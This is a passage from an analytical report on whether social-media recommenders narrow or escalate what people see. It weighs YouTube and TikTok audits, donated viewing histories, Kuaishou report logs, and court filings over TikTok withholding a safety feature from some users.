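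They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125, of which 93 leaned far right and 32 were centrist. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched. One account then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three switched to a rule: always take the top video in the sidebar, take a random sidebar video, or take a random homepage video. The part of the viewing that the team attributes to the person's own preference is

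preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

Under all three rules, the recommendations were on average less partisan than the person's own choices. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for homepage videos, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 to 0.003. For someone who had watched 30 of them, following the recommendations would have moderated their viewing by a further 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation. The gap hardly changed from the first recommendation to the sixtieth, so the rule-following accounts did not drift towards the extremes relative to the people they had copied.

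This is the strongest audit evidence against escalation on YouTube, but the comparison measures only what the recommender adds after the viewing histories were collected. The histories came from people who already used YouTube, and some of what they watched had presumably come from its recommendations. If those recommendations had already shifted their tastes, the method would count the shifted tastes as their own.

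The team also tested how long far-right recommendations persist after a user's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to the history of a centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a small share remained on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust but the sidebar did not. At five videos a day, 30 videos take six days and 90 take eighteen. However, the accounts watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't rule out that a slower test would give different results.

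### Real histories with scripted clicks

Brown's team used real people instead of automated accounts, so the recommendations reflected each person's real history, but told them which recommendations to click. An early analysis, described in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, covered 527 YouTube users in the autumn of 2020. Each installed a browser extension, started from a video randomly assigned from a set of 25, and clicked the recommendation in a fixed position, such as the third, for 20 steps.

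By the end, liberals and conservatives received slightly different recommendations, with a great deal of overlap. The researchers then looked for individual paths that had become both narrow and extreme, meaning that the recommendations varied little and were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all those in the study. Fourteen people, or about 3%, had such a path. On a platform of YouTube's size, 3% could still be a large number of people, and an average would not reveal them.

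*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found content rabbit holes but no radicalization pathways, meaning that recommendations became narrower but not more extreme. It also found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour.

The YouTube audits still disagree on the political direction of recommendations. Haroon's and Brown's teams both found a pull to the right, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 automated accounts, found a pull to the left. Haroon's team scored videos by who shared them on Twitter and Brown's by where they appeared on Reddit, so differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The more recent audits agree more about escalation. Where they find any, it is slight or limited to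 a minority of paths.

### TikTok: cooking, climate and politics

Pecher and colleagues ran 68 TikTok accounts from American internet addresses, most in September 2025 and four in January 2026. The runs lasted 10 or 16 days, with up to about an hour of scrolling a day, and the accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos. A language model determined in real time whether an account should watch each video, based on the video's description and a transcript of its sound.

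Half of the 64 accounts in the September runs began with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic. Videos that matched either interest soon made up around 70% of their feeds, but almost all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after three days made hardly any difference.

The other 32 accounts started with the polarising topic alone, though they still watched and liked any cooking videos TikTok offered. There were eight accounts per topic, and they scrolled for 15 days.

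| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

Feeds narrowed strongly for accounts that started with politics, which made up roughly 60% to 80% of what they saw, except during two short periods when TikTok tried other material. Cooking videos replaced climate and vaccine videos, which is the reverse of a rabbit hole. Accounts that had searched for anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos about vaccines, for or against, in 15 days.

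Popularity alone is unlikely to explain the contrast, since the team found that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may restrict topics associated with misinformation, and it often blocked the team's searches about climate change. The viewing rule also contributed, because once TikTok offered an account few climate videos, the account had little except cooking videos to like, and each like brought more of them. An account that skipped the cooking videos might have been shown more videos on its original topic.

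The audit measured which side of an issue each video took but not how extreme the video was, so it can't detect escalation. It also didn't test stickiness, because no account simulated losing interest in its topic.

When accounts started with one political side, TikTok mostly gave them more of that side. The four accounts that started with both sides received mainly left-leaning videos, whose share of their political videos grew from about 85% to 90%. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a skew towards Republican content instead. The audits ran more than a year apart, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that their left-leaning result may reflect political events at the time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran several earlier audits and found that the results had changed significantly, so a TikTok audit is best taken to describe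 only the weeks in which it ran. The platform changed so often that the team had to rewrite its code during the work.

### Accounts posing as thirteen-year-olds

In 2023 the human rights organisation Amnesty International and its technical partners ran more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours on TikTok, almost half of the videos shown to the accounts were related to mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as were shown to accounts that had shown no interest in mental health. Researchers also operated three accounts by hand in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, and rewatched any video about mental health. Within 3 to 20 minutes, more than half of the videos in those feeds were about mental health struggles. TikTok responded that its rules ban content that promotes suicide or self-harm.

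For Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher repeated the exercise in France in July and August 2025, using three accounts registered as 13-year-olds. The researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else.

| Time on TikTok | What the accounts received |
|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Videos about sadness or disillusionment on all three, before any signal of interest |
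| 15–20 minutes | Feeds almost entirely about mental health, with up to half the videos sad or depressive |
| 45 minutes | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts on two accounts |
| Under 3 hours | Videos expressing suicidal thoughts on all three |
| Third or fourth hour | Videos that stated or alluded to suicide methods on two accounts |

The recommendations narrowed very quickly in the first 20 minutes. The later hours look like escalation of a kind that could endanger a child in distress, but when a type of video first appears is weak evidence that it is becoming more common. If a constant one in 200 videos expressed suicidal thoughts, a viewer would typically scroll through a couple of hundred videos before seeing one, long after the first sad video. Amnesty International also reports that videos romanticising suicide became more numerous over time, which is better evidence of escalation,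 though it gives no hourly counts. TikTok says that it breaks up concentrations of videos about sadness and hopelessness, but the researcher saw no sign of this.

Amnesty International then ran a more controlled test with 12 automated accounts. Most replayed the first part of one hand-operated account's history, with the same viewing times, while others watched only harmless videos. The researchers then collected 201 recommendations per account without sending TikTok any further reactions. When sad or depressive videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of its history, almost 13% of its recommendations were sad or depressive. When they made up 7.6% of the history, the share of such recommendations was 16%.

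TikTok recommended sad videos at a rate well above their share of the account's viewing history. But the larger shares of sad videos came from longer viewing histories, so the test can't fully separate the effect of watching more sad videos from the effect of watching more videos overall. Videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more of the same, but less strongly than sad videos did. The controlled test therefore provides stronger evidence for narrowing than for escalation.

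Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of the recommendations in this test, compared with almost half in 2023. This doesn't establish that TikTok had become safer, because the tests differed in design and country, and some of the videos in the original history were no longer available to replay. Amnesty International describes 12 accounts as a small sample and acknowledges that watching every sad video twice may not represent how a real teenager behaves.

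The tests also do not establish whether a child's account gets more protection than an adult's. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compared ten accounts registered as 13-year-olds in Italy with ten registered as slightly over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos over four days. According to Jamie and colleagues' summary, the two groups encountered harmful content at nearly identical rates.

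### Misogyny over seven days

Few audits have followed the severity of content for longer than a few hours. *Normalizing toxicity* (Regehr, Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, did so for misogyny on TikTok. The team interviewed young people who had engaged with misogynistic content and used the interviews to create four profiles: a lonely young man, someone interested in mental health and neurodiversity, someone interested in fitness and dating, and someone already angry and drawn to men's rights material. In August and September 2023, a researcher set up a new account for each profile and spent an hour a day on it for seven days, watching videos that matched the profile in full. The researcher never searched, liked or commented.

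The share of misogynistic videos rose from 13% to 56% over five days. According to the team, the tone also changed, from sympathy with loneliness to anger and blame directed at women. Misogyny kept rising until the seventh day for the lonely and angry profiles. For the other two profiles, milder videos about topics such as "how women think" began to replace openly misogynistic ones.

This is some of the most direct audit evidence of escalation, but the researcher saved only videos that matched the profile. The 56% figure is the misogynistic share of those saved videos, and the share of the whole feed could be much lower. If 40 of every 100 videos matched, for example, about 22% of the feed would be misogynistic. Several profiles also included themes such as male victimhood and men's rights from the start, so the viewing rule favoured material close to misogyny. A second researcher checked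 the first one's coding, which makes the labels more reliable, but the study had no comparison account that watched videos at random. The labels recorded whether a video was misogynistic, while the change from sympathy to anger was the team's interpretation.

### What a script leaves out

An automated account follows the same rule throughout an audit, whereas the habituated Ana of the earlier model comes to find mild videos dull and so changes what she watches. An audit can therefore show whether a platform offers stronger videos, but not whether those videos create an appetite for more. This can make a feed look safer than it is. A feed that offers a few harsh videos among many mild ones might keep the same mixture for an automated account, yet become steadily harsher for a person who begins to choose the harsh ones.

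Fixed rules can also make a feed look worse than it would for most people. A real user may watch one sad video, skip the next and then look for football. The simulation of the amplification paradox showed how a recommender can lead random clickers towards niche material that users with ordinary tastes would skip. Hosseinmardi's team reduced this problem by copying real histories, but once its accounts switched to a rule, they no longer reflected users' choices. A platform may also experiment more with new accounts because it has little data on them. Pecher and colleagues warn that this could have biased their results.

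Because researchers set how long each automated account watches and when it comes back, an audit can't measure whether a feed makes people leave or use the app more. Amnesty International's accounts kept scrolling for three or four hours whatever appeared. Some teenagers would have closed the app after the first few upsetting videos, and others might have stayed because they were upset. Those reactions determine whether such a feed gains or loses visits, which is what a retention reward measures.

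Audits with automated accounts provide almost no evidence of what a platform's algorithm is trained to achieve. If a feed fills with sad videos after an account rewatches them, the result is equally consistent with a myopic recommender that predicts watch time and with one trained for long-term retention that has learned that sad videos bring people back. The accounts varied what they watched and for how long, but those that ran for several days usually returned on a schedule unrelated to what they had seen.

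An audit could vary when its accounts return to the platform. Two sets of accounts would watch the same kinds of videos for the same lengths of time. One set would return within an hour after intense sessions and a day later after mild ones, and the other would do the opposite. If the first set's feeds became more intense than the second's, the platform would probably be responding to return times. If the two sets' feeds did not differ, the platform might still recommend videos for their effect on returns, because it could have learned from millions of other users which videos bring people back.

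## Viewing records of real users

Real people behave less consistently than the scripted accounts in an audit. They tire of a topic, return to it after a bad week, or stop using the app, and their viewing records capture some of this.

### Where the records come from

Researchers obtain viewing records in three main ways. With data donation, people download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers. With a browser panel, volunteers install software that logs the pages they visit. Platform logs come from the company, which may analyse them itself or publish a sample.

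Donated histories come only from people willing to share them. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) collected 347 TikTok histories and paid each person up to $20. They aimed their advertisements at American adults, but about half of the participants lived in Africa, and 91% were 34 or younger. The sample left out people who had quit TikTok, who matter a great deal in a study of retention. A sample of adults also provides little evidence about teenagers, although 68% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use TikTok (Pew Research Center, 2026).

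Browser panels often don't record viewing on phones. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a panel that covered only Chrome and Firefox, and no mobile devices. People who agree to install tracking software may also differ from those who refuse. After weighting, 33% of the 4,000 people surveyed for the study had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 19% of those who installed the software. Most of the extremist channels in the study were on the far right, so the panel may have missed part of their audience.

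A platform's own logs cover all its users, including those on phones and those who later quit. A company can also use them to review one person's viewing video by video. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes TikTok doing this with a teenager's account. But outsiders see only the logs a company releases.

### Growing use of TikTok

The 347 histories contain 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022. The histories list when each video started but not how long the person watched it, so Zannettou and colleagues estimated watch time from the gap between the start of one video and the start of the next. The team treated any gap over 105 seconds as a break.

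On their first recorded day, participants watched 107 videos on average. After 80 days of use, the average was consistently above 200. Time spent rose from 29 minutes a day to more than 50 after 120 days. Only 26% of participants had 120 days of data, but the pattern was the same in that group alone.

These figures leave out days when a person didn't open TikTok. Someone who went from half an hour every day to an hour every other day would appear to have doubled their use, although their total had not changed. The study is therefore evidence of longer use on active days, whereas a reward for returning is meant to shorten the gaps between visits.

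Participants watched a steady 45% or so of videos to the end as their use grew, though they liked a growing share of them. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to predict which short videos someone will finish. Alternatively, TikTok may deliberately mix in videos that people will skip, because unpredictable rewards keep people coming back, as they do in gambling. The viewing histories are compatible with both explanations.

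In 2025 the Washington Post asked readers for their TikTok histories. More than 1,100 people sent in six months of viewing history, and the newspaper collected details of 14.8 million videos, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The project's entry on the Online Journalism Awards website describes this as the largest database of TikTok user data ever assembled and contrasts the approach with earlier journalism, which relied on small samples or automated accounts.

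Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, summarises the findings on time spent, which she says cover 800 American users.

| Point in the records | Light users, minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Start | 32 |
| After 1 week | 45 |
| After 1 month | 54 |
| After 5 months | 71 |

Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day. Light users' time more than doubled, but part of that rise could come from how the newspaper chose the group. If it classed people by their use in the first few days, some "light" users would have been regular users having a quiet week, whose use would have risen without any change of habit. The same effect should have lowered the heavy users' average, which did not fall, so the grouping is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

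Both studies suggest that people who stay on TikTok use it more over time. Neither has a control group, so the growth could come from better recommendations, friends sending more videos, or a change in people's free time.

### Measuring stickiness

In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, the Post also sorted the videos in nearly 900 of the histories by topic, using keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. For each mental health video, it counted the mental health videos among the 50 before it and the 50 after it, and took the difference. It averaged these differences separately for videos that people had watched at least 90% of the way through and videos they had skipped.

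The Post found that undoing the effect of one full view of a mental health video took 2.2 skips, compared with 1.3 for cats and for politics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana's next 50 videos include 1.1 more on mental health than her previous 50 after she watches one in full, and 0.5 fewer after she skips one. Undoing one full view then takes 1.1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.2 skips. Mental health videos also outlasted Taylor Swift videos, and watching videos about romantic relationships made mental health videos more likely to appear.

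A topic can have a high ratio because watching one video brings many more, which is closer to narrowing, or because skipping one removes few, which is stickiness in the strict sense. The Post found that mental health content both entered feeds more easily and was harder to remove.

TikTok's records lack watch duration and taps on the "not interested" button, as iPhone in Canada notes. The Post therefore had to infer who had watched 90% of a video, presumably from the gaps between videos, so a video playing on an unattended phone can be counted as watched. The missing taps probably bias the result in TikTok's favour. When someone skips a video and also taps "not interested", the method attributes the tap's effect to the skip. If people use the button more often on mental health videos, the topic is even stickier than the figures suggest.

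A greater difficulty is that people make many other choices during those 50 videos, such as skipping one clip about ADHD and then watching the next two. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggested that mental health videos may be hard to get out of the feed because users want them only sometimes. The feed would then keep offering them because people keep accepting some. Comparing the topic with cats corrects for this only if people's interest in cats comes and goes in the same way. TikTok's spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system works.

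Some of the users the Post interviewed also described escalation. Amy Russell, 35, credited TikTok with leading her to an ADHD diagnosis that improved her life, but she then could not get rid of the videos, which seemed to her to grow stranger and less trustworthy. Ace Bannon, 19, began with videos about the characteristics of autism and later received video after video of autistic adults describing childhood trauma. The analysis counted topics but did not rate intensity, so the evidence for escalation here comes from interviews with a few people. A topic can also persist and cause distress without dominating a feed. Only about one in 11 of Russell's videos concerned mental health, far below the almost half that Amnesty International's automated accounts received in 2023.

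### Who watches extreme videos on YouTube

The YouTube panels recorded how people reached videos as well as what they watched. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), an earlier study by Hosseinmardi's team, used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people reached 36% to 41% of far-right and similar videos from outside YouTube, and a comparable share from other YouTube videos. These records did not include the recommendations on the screen or the channels people subscribed to.

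Chen and colleagues tracked 1,181 people from July to December 2020, using software that saved a copy of each YouTube page the participants viewed, with its list of recommended videos. The team looked for videos from two lists of channels compiled by earlier researchers and monitoring groups. "Alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, present discredited views as marginalised ones. "Extremist" channels include those of white supremacists.

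Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video and 6% any extremist one. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, so the detailed figures for extremist viewing depend on the habits of very few people.

Most views came from people who had already chosen this material in some form. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of alternative views, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. About half of the views followed a visit to another website, such as a search engine or social media site, compared with about 41% for other kinds of video. YouTube's own search led to alternative and extremist videos relatively less often than to other videos.

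Many participants had answered questions about hostile sexism in 2018, two years before the tracking. The team's model predicts that someone with the lowest score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes.

To count "rabbit hole" events, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions one after another.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
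|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The definition describes a form of escalation, but only a single step between broad types of channel, so it would not count someone who moved from a mild alternative channel to a harsh one. The team also found no rise in alternative or extremist viewing during longer sessions.

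This is good evidence that in late 2020 YouTube seldom led people to these channels if they had no such subscriptions. It is weaker evidence about how the existing audience formed. The third and fourth conditions exclude subscribers because a subscription indicates that someone wants the material, but a recommendation may have led to the subscription. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. Liu and colleagues likewise note that Chen's findings leave open whether recommendations gave these viewers their first exposure.

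YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations could have increased some participants' resentment before the 2018 survey. They treat their count as a lower bound.

### Angry videos and more extreme views

A panel can also show whether people's opinions changed while researchers were recording what they watched. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. For topics such as abortion and immigration, participants rated statements about supporting groups that break the law or use violence for their cause. Each person answered on two topics, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more.

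They classed people as "more extreme" if that rise was at least one standard deviation above average, or about 1.45 points on a seven-point scale. After they removed anyone who had watched fewer than 50 YouTube videos, 52 people remained in this group and 286 in a group whose views had changed little.

The researchers then counted words associated with anger, grievance and other warning signs in the videos' titles and transcripts. Over the whole year, the "more extreme" group's videos scored 6.8% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance than the other group's. But between the first quarter and the last, anger in the "more extreme" group's videos fell by 31% and grievance fell by 20%, while anger in the other group's videos rose by 11%. If increasingly angry videos had been driving people towards extreme views, the "more extreme" group's videos should have become angrier.

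The decline fits better with the idea that people were already drawn to angry material, although a burst of it early in the year could have had a delayed effect. The decline doesn't rule out escalation on other measures, such as hostile or divisive language about out-groups. Words referring to out-groups became more common in both groups' viewing.

The statistical tests also make the differences look more certain than they are. Chandio and Nithyanand compared thousands of random samples drawn from each group's viewing, which treats repeated draws from the same 52 people as new evidence. Even a change of 0.2% counts as significant by this method. Word counts can mislead too, because a calm news report about an angry crowd can score much like a rant.

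The researchers used Granger tests to examine which way the influence ran between uploads and viewing. These tests compare two forecasts of, for example, the level of anger in the videos people watch on a given day. One forecast uses only their past viewing, and the other also uses the level of anger in recent uploads. If the second forecast is significantly better, uploads help to predict viewing. The researchers then ran the same test in the other direction, to see whether viewing helps to predict uploads.

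For the "more extreme" group, anger in uploads predicted anger in viewing, and vice versa, both with a lag of three days. Chandio and Nithyanand interpret this as a feedback loop between creators and audiences, but note that the tests do not establish causes. The group's favoured channels included CNN, Fox and MSNBC, and 52 viewers can't have changed what those companies published. At most, their viewing reflects the demand of a much larger audience. An event such as the invasion of Ukraine could also have made both uploads and viewing angrier, at different speeds.

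Watching the videos could therefore have changed people's views, their views could have led them to the videos, or the news could have influenced both. The researchers had no record of what YouTube recommended, so even proof that angry videos had an effect would not show that the algorithm had recommended them.

### Videos that came back after a report

Platform logs can include users' direct statements that they did not want a video, which TikTok's donated histories lack. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of Kuaishou logs from spring 2022. Of the 27,000 users in the data, they selected 7,601 who had tapped "Report" or "Do not recommend" at least once. They treated both buttons as reports, though users may tap the second only because they find a video dull.

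About 8% of these users, roughly 600 people or 2% of the original sample, later received a video they had already reported. Another 8% or so reported a video the second time they saw it but not the first. The table gives the average watch time for videos that came up twice.

| What the user did | First viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Never reported the video | 2.7 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
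| Reported it only the second time | 0.5 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Reported it only the first time | 1.4 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Reported it both times | 7.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

People who reported a video only on the second viewing watched it about 20 times as long as on the first. De Toni and colleagues suggest they may have been examining it before reporting it. Second viewings were also much longer for videos that nobody reported, so the increase isn't limited to unwanted videos. In the last row, the two times are so close that some pairs could be one viewing that the log recorded twice. If so, fewer than 8% of users received a reported video again.

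A system trained on watch time would misinterpret these viewings. Kuaishou's RLUR, for example, gives a point for each second watched and subtracts nothing for a report. Before any rescaling, a video that someone watches for 10.7 seconds and then reports earns 10.7 points, while one they skip after 2.7 seconds without objecting earns 2.7. The reported video scores about four times as high, and the longer second viewing makes the user appear to have started liking it.

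Reports could correct this error, but they are rare. Even among these users, 60% reported fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Watch time can't replace the missing reports, because people watched a similar fraction of a video whether or not they reported it. De Toni and colleagues propose using very short views as an early sign of unwanted content. But people also skipped many unreported videos almost immediately, so a system that relied on this sign would remove many harmless videos.

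The analysis followed individual videos, and the logs show that reporting a video did not always block it. But a user who reports a clip about self-harm usually wants fewer clips of that kind, not just the removal of one. The logs don't show how quickly similar clips disappeared, which is the question the Post's measure of stickiness addresses.

### One record, two explanations

Ana's viewing history could be identical whether her feed created her interest in dieting videos or responded to an interest she already had. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know what she would have watched with a different feed, but her history covers only the feed she had.

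A more detailed record doesn't solve this. Earlier viewing influences each recommendation, and earlier recommendations influenced that viewing, so which of the two appears to come first may depend on when the record begins. This is why Hosseinmardi and colleagues, after their study of browsing records, turned to automated accounts that could start from the same history and follow a different path.

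Return visits raise the same problem. If Ana's records show that she comes back sooner after intense sessions, the videos may have drawn her back, or an anxious week may have led her both to choose intense videos and to check her phone more often.

RLUR's ranking weights are partly random, so two people with similar histories sometimes get different videos for reasons unrelated to their tastes. A company that records the random part could check whether people who happened to get more intense videos later chose more of them or returned sooner. Outside researchers can't make that comparison, because donated histories and browser panels don't show which recommendations were due to chance.

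## Company documents, court filings and regulators' findings

Lawsuits have made public a few of the experiments that platforms run on their own users. Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube face thousands of claims from state attorneys general, school districts and individual users, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). In these cases, companies must give the other side internal documents, which can reveal what they tested, what they measured and what their staff thought about it.

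Lawyers quote the passages that help their case. In its complaint against TikTok, Massachusetts quotes the company's head of child safety policy, who said that children watch because "the algo[rithm] is really good" and that the company should think about what this displaces, such as sleep. The state's lawyers left out the words between the two remarks, which might have changed the impression they give. The quotation is also one employee's opinion rather than a measurement.

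Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports that many documents in the state cases against TikTok are under seal or heavily redacted. Hoang, in *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, argues that scientists who call the harm unproven should add that the companies' secrecy is part of the reason. Hoang is not neutral, since Hoang runs Tournesol, a non-profit that designs an alternative recommender, but the point is fair. Missing results are not evidence that a product is either safe or harmful.

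How much weight a claim deserves also depends on the stage that a case has reached.

| Stage | What has happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | One side has made a claim in a complaint | What that side says it can prove |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | A judge has decided whether the claim would break the law if it were true | Nothing about whether it is true |
| Preliminary finding | A regulator has set out its case, and the company can still reply | What the regulator believes after investigating |
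| Settlement | The two sides have agreed to end the case | What the company will pay or change |
| Verdict | A jury or judge has decided after hearing both sides | Whether the company is liable, often for several features together |

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when people watched them repeatedly. In August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that TikTok had withheld this safeguard from 10% of its American users, or about 15 million people at the time. The report drew on a confidential 2023 company document, which TikTok had handed over in litigation and a court had sealed.

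TikTok kept a random group of users on the old version of the feed to measure the effects of the new version, a test it called a "backtest". The test ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a letter to TikTok's executives, US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) accept that companies commonly test whether a change is effective. They object that TikTok included minors in the test and seemed most interested in whether the safeguard would reduce engagement.

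The document gives the senators some support on the second point. It describes the decision as "a delicate balance" between users' safety and TikTok's ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other "core metrics", as quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026).

Press accounts describe the measure differently. Claims Journal refers to time spent on the platform and Stanciuc to "stickiness". Stickiness here is a business metric, unrelated to how long a topic stays in a feed. Companies commonly calculate it by dividing daily users by monthly users. If 100 million people open an app in a month and 60 million open it on an average day, its stickiness is 60%, and the average user opens it on 18 of 30 days. If TikTok used this definition, it was measuring something very close to retention.

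### A review of one account

TikTok compiled the confidential document, a 14-page review of a single account, in March 2023 after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The account belonged to a 16-year-old boy from New York. TikTok had randomly assigned him to the group without the safeguard on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month.

TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. They found that 73% followed the platform's rules but had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and almost 10% broke the rules.

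More than four fifths of this boy's feed was either sad or against the rules, which is severe narrowing. For Amnesty International's automated accounts, which were built to show an interest in mental health, the share was a little under half after five or six hours. The two studies used different categories, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

The figures also show that the share of rule-breaking videos is a weak measure of a feed. A metric such as YouTube's violative view rate would have counted fewer than one in ten of these videos. The safeguard was meant for much of the rest, which TikTok allows individually but had recognised as potentially harmful in large numbers.

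The percentages cover only two weeks, with no comparison to earlier viewing, so they can't show how quickly the feed narrowed or whether the videos became more intense.

The reviewers wrote that TikTok's protections against filter bubbles had not applied to this account "by design", and that this caused the concentration of dark material. Their access to the system makes this explanation somewhat more credible. But nobody can observe the feed he would have had with the protections on, so it is unknown whether they would have removed most of these videos or only a few.

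The feed's role in his death is even harder to establish. The same viewing history could have arisen because distress led him to watch sad videos or because sad videos deepened his distress. Blackburn told Carville that the boy had been happy and had no mental health issues beforehand. If so, an existing illness is less likely to explain what he watched, but something else in his life could still have contributed.

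TikTok also reviewed this account because its owner had died by suicide. The test groups had many millions of people, so some would have died by suicide during the test whichever feed they had. One death in the group without the safeguard cannot show whether such deaths were more common there.

### What the unpublished results could show

The full experiment could answer some of these questions, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked for the complete results, including any differences between the groups.

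Comparing how much repetitive, potentially harmful content each group received would show whether the safeguard worked. If people with the safeguard opened the app less often than those without it, the content it removed had probably been drawing people back, and rewarding a recommender for return visits would favour showing more of it. If they opened the app at least as often, such a reward would not favour that content and might even discourage it.

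No one could tell from the mathematical models whether such content brings people back more or less often. In its experiment, TikTok changed how much of this content people received and kept the change in place long enough to observe their habits. It did not change how far ahead its recommender planned.

The test was also very precise. If 60% of users open the app on a given day and the other 135 million Americans on TikTok form the comparison group, a rough calculation suggests that one day's data could reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 percentage points, or 0.06% of daily users. With 1.5 million people in the control group instead of 15 million, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.11 points, or 0.19% of daily users. Kuaishou's engineers treated a 0.1% change in daily users as meaningful, so a company with similar standards would have a commercial reason to keep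 the larger group. A safety team testing only whether the safeguard reduced harmful content could have used a much smaller group.

Most people's feeds probably contained little of this material for the safeguard to remove, so even with the full results, the useful comparison would be between people in the two groups who were already watching a lot of sad videos when the test began. The results would not show how anyone felt unless TikTok also ran surveys.

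### TikTok's answers

The senators sent their letter on 19 August 2026 and asked for answers to 13 questions by 1 September. They wanted the number of minors in each group, the names of employees who knew about the test, and an unredacted copy of the review. They write that when they asked TikTok in 2021 for its research on teenagers' mental health, the company sent reports that outsiders had already published and screenshots of its own website.

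TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter. On 5 September, four days after the deadline, Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek news report, reported that Bloomberg was publishing the document that TikTok "did not want" the two senators to see. The headline suggests that TikTok did not supply it willingly.

TikTok has said that it is "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it removes content that breaks its rules. Such removal doesn't affect the 73% of videos that broke no rules. When a member of the House asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, about the boy's death at a congressional hearing in March 2023, Chew replied that the company takes such issues "very seriously" and offers mental health resources to people who search for content about suicide. People who were shown such content in their feeds without searching for it would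 not see those resources.

According to Claims Journal, TikTok confirmed in a New York court filing that part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience" in some tests, but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users.

Whether that denial is right depends on what the control group is compared with. The group kept its existing feed, so the test did not make that feed worse. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, compares the group with the other 90% of users, who received a safeguard that TikTok had developed and believed worth launching. By that standard, the control group was less safe if the safeguard worked, and the unpublished results would show whether it did.

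### Placebo versions of the reset tool

James sued TikTok in October 2024. Her complaint objected to autoplay, push notifications, beauty filters and the "for you" feed (MediaPost, *TikTok Must Face NY Suit Over Teens' Mental Health*). In May 2025 a judge allowed the case to proceed but struck out allegations about children's privacy law and TikTok's relationship with China (Mealey's, *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit*, 2025).

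James filed an updated complaint at the end of August 2026, and a judge unsealed it on 7 October. It contains a new allegation about "Algo Refresh", a tool that resets a user's recommendations. The tool is a remedy for topics that persist in a user's feed, a problem the Washington Post's analysis found to be worse for mental health videos than for many other kinds.

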